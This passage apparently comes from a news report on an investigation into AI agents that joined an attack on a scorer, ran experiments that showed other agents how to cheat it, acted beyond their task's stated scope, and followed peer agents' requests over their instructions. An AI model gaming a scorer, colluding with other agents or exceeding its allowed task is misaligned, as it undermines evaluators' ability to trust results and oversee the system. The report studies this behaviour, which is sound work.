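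The agents seem to have understood their task. Their instructions clearly limited them to the specified weakness, and they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside the task's scope. Some may still have joined the attack because they mistook other agents' requests for instructions, or out of habit, as one researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

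Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to run experiments on the scorer that gave other agents information about how to cheat. These experiments look like an example of Cohen's second assumption, that an advanced agent weighs the downsides of an experiment against the value of what it would learn. However, most of the benefit went to other agents. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to take part unless it expected to fail anyway. Some did expect to fail, because they thought the scorer would find the illegitimate string in their records. Agents also wrote about helping their peers, so the pursuit of their own scores doesn't explain everything they did.

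These findings come from six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 records, because many were millions of tokens long. That model made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and was one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. Almost all the records came from agents that had used the message board, a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. The investigators also couldn't run the main model involved, so they couldn't test whether it would still have attacked if it had held a different belief about the scorer.

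They also did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to check whether particular reinforcement learning runs had strengthened the behaviour. If earlier runs had rewarded agents for deceiving a scorer, the attack could partly reflect a habit. Otherwise, the agents more likely worked out what to do from their beliefs about the score.
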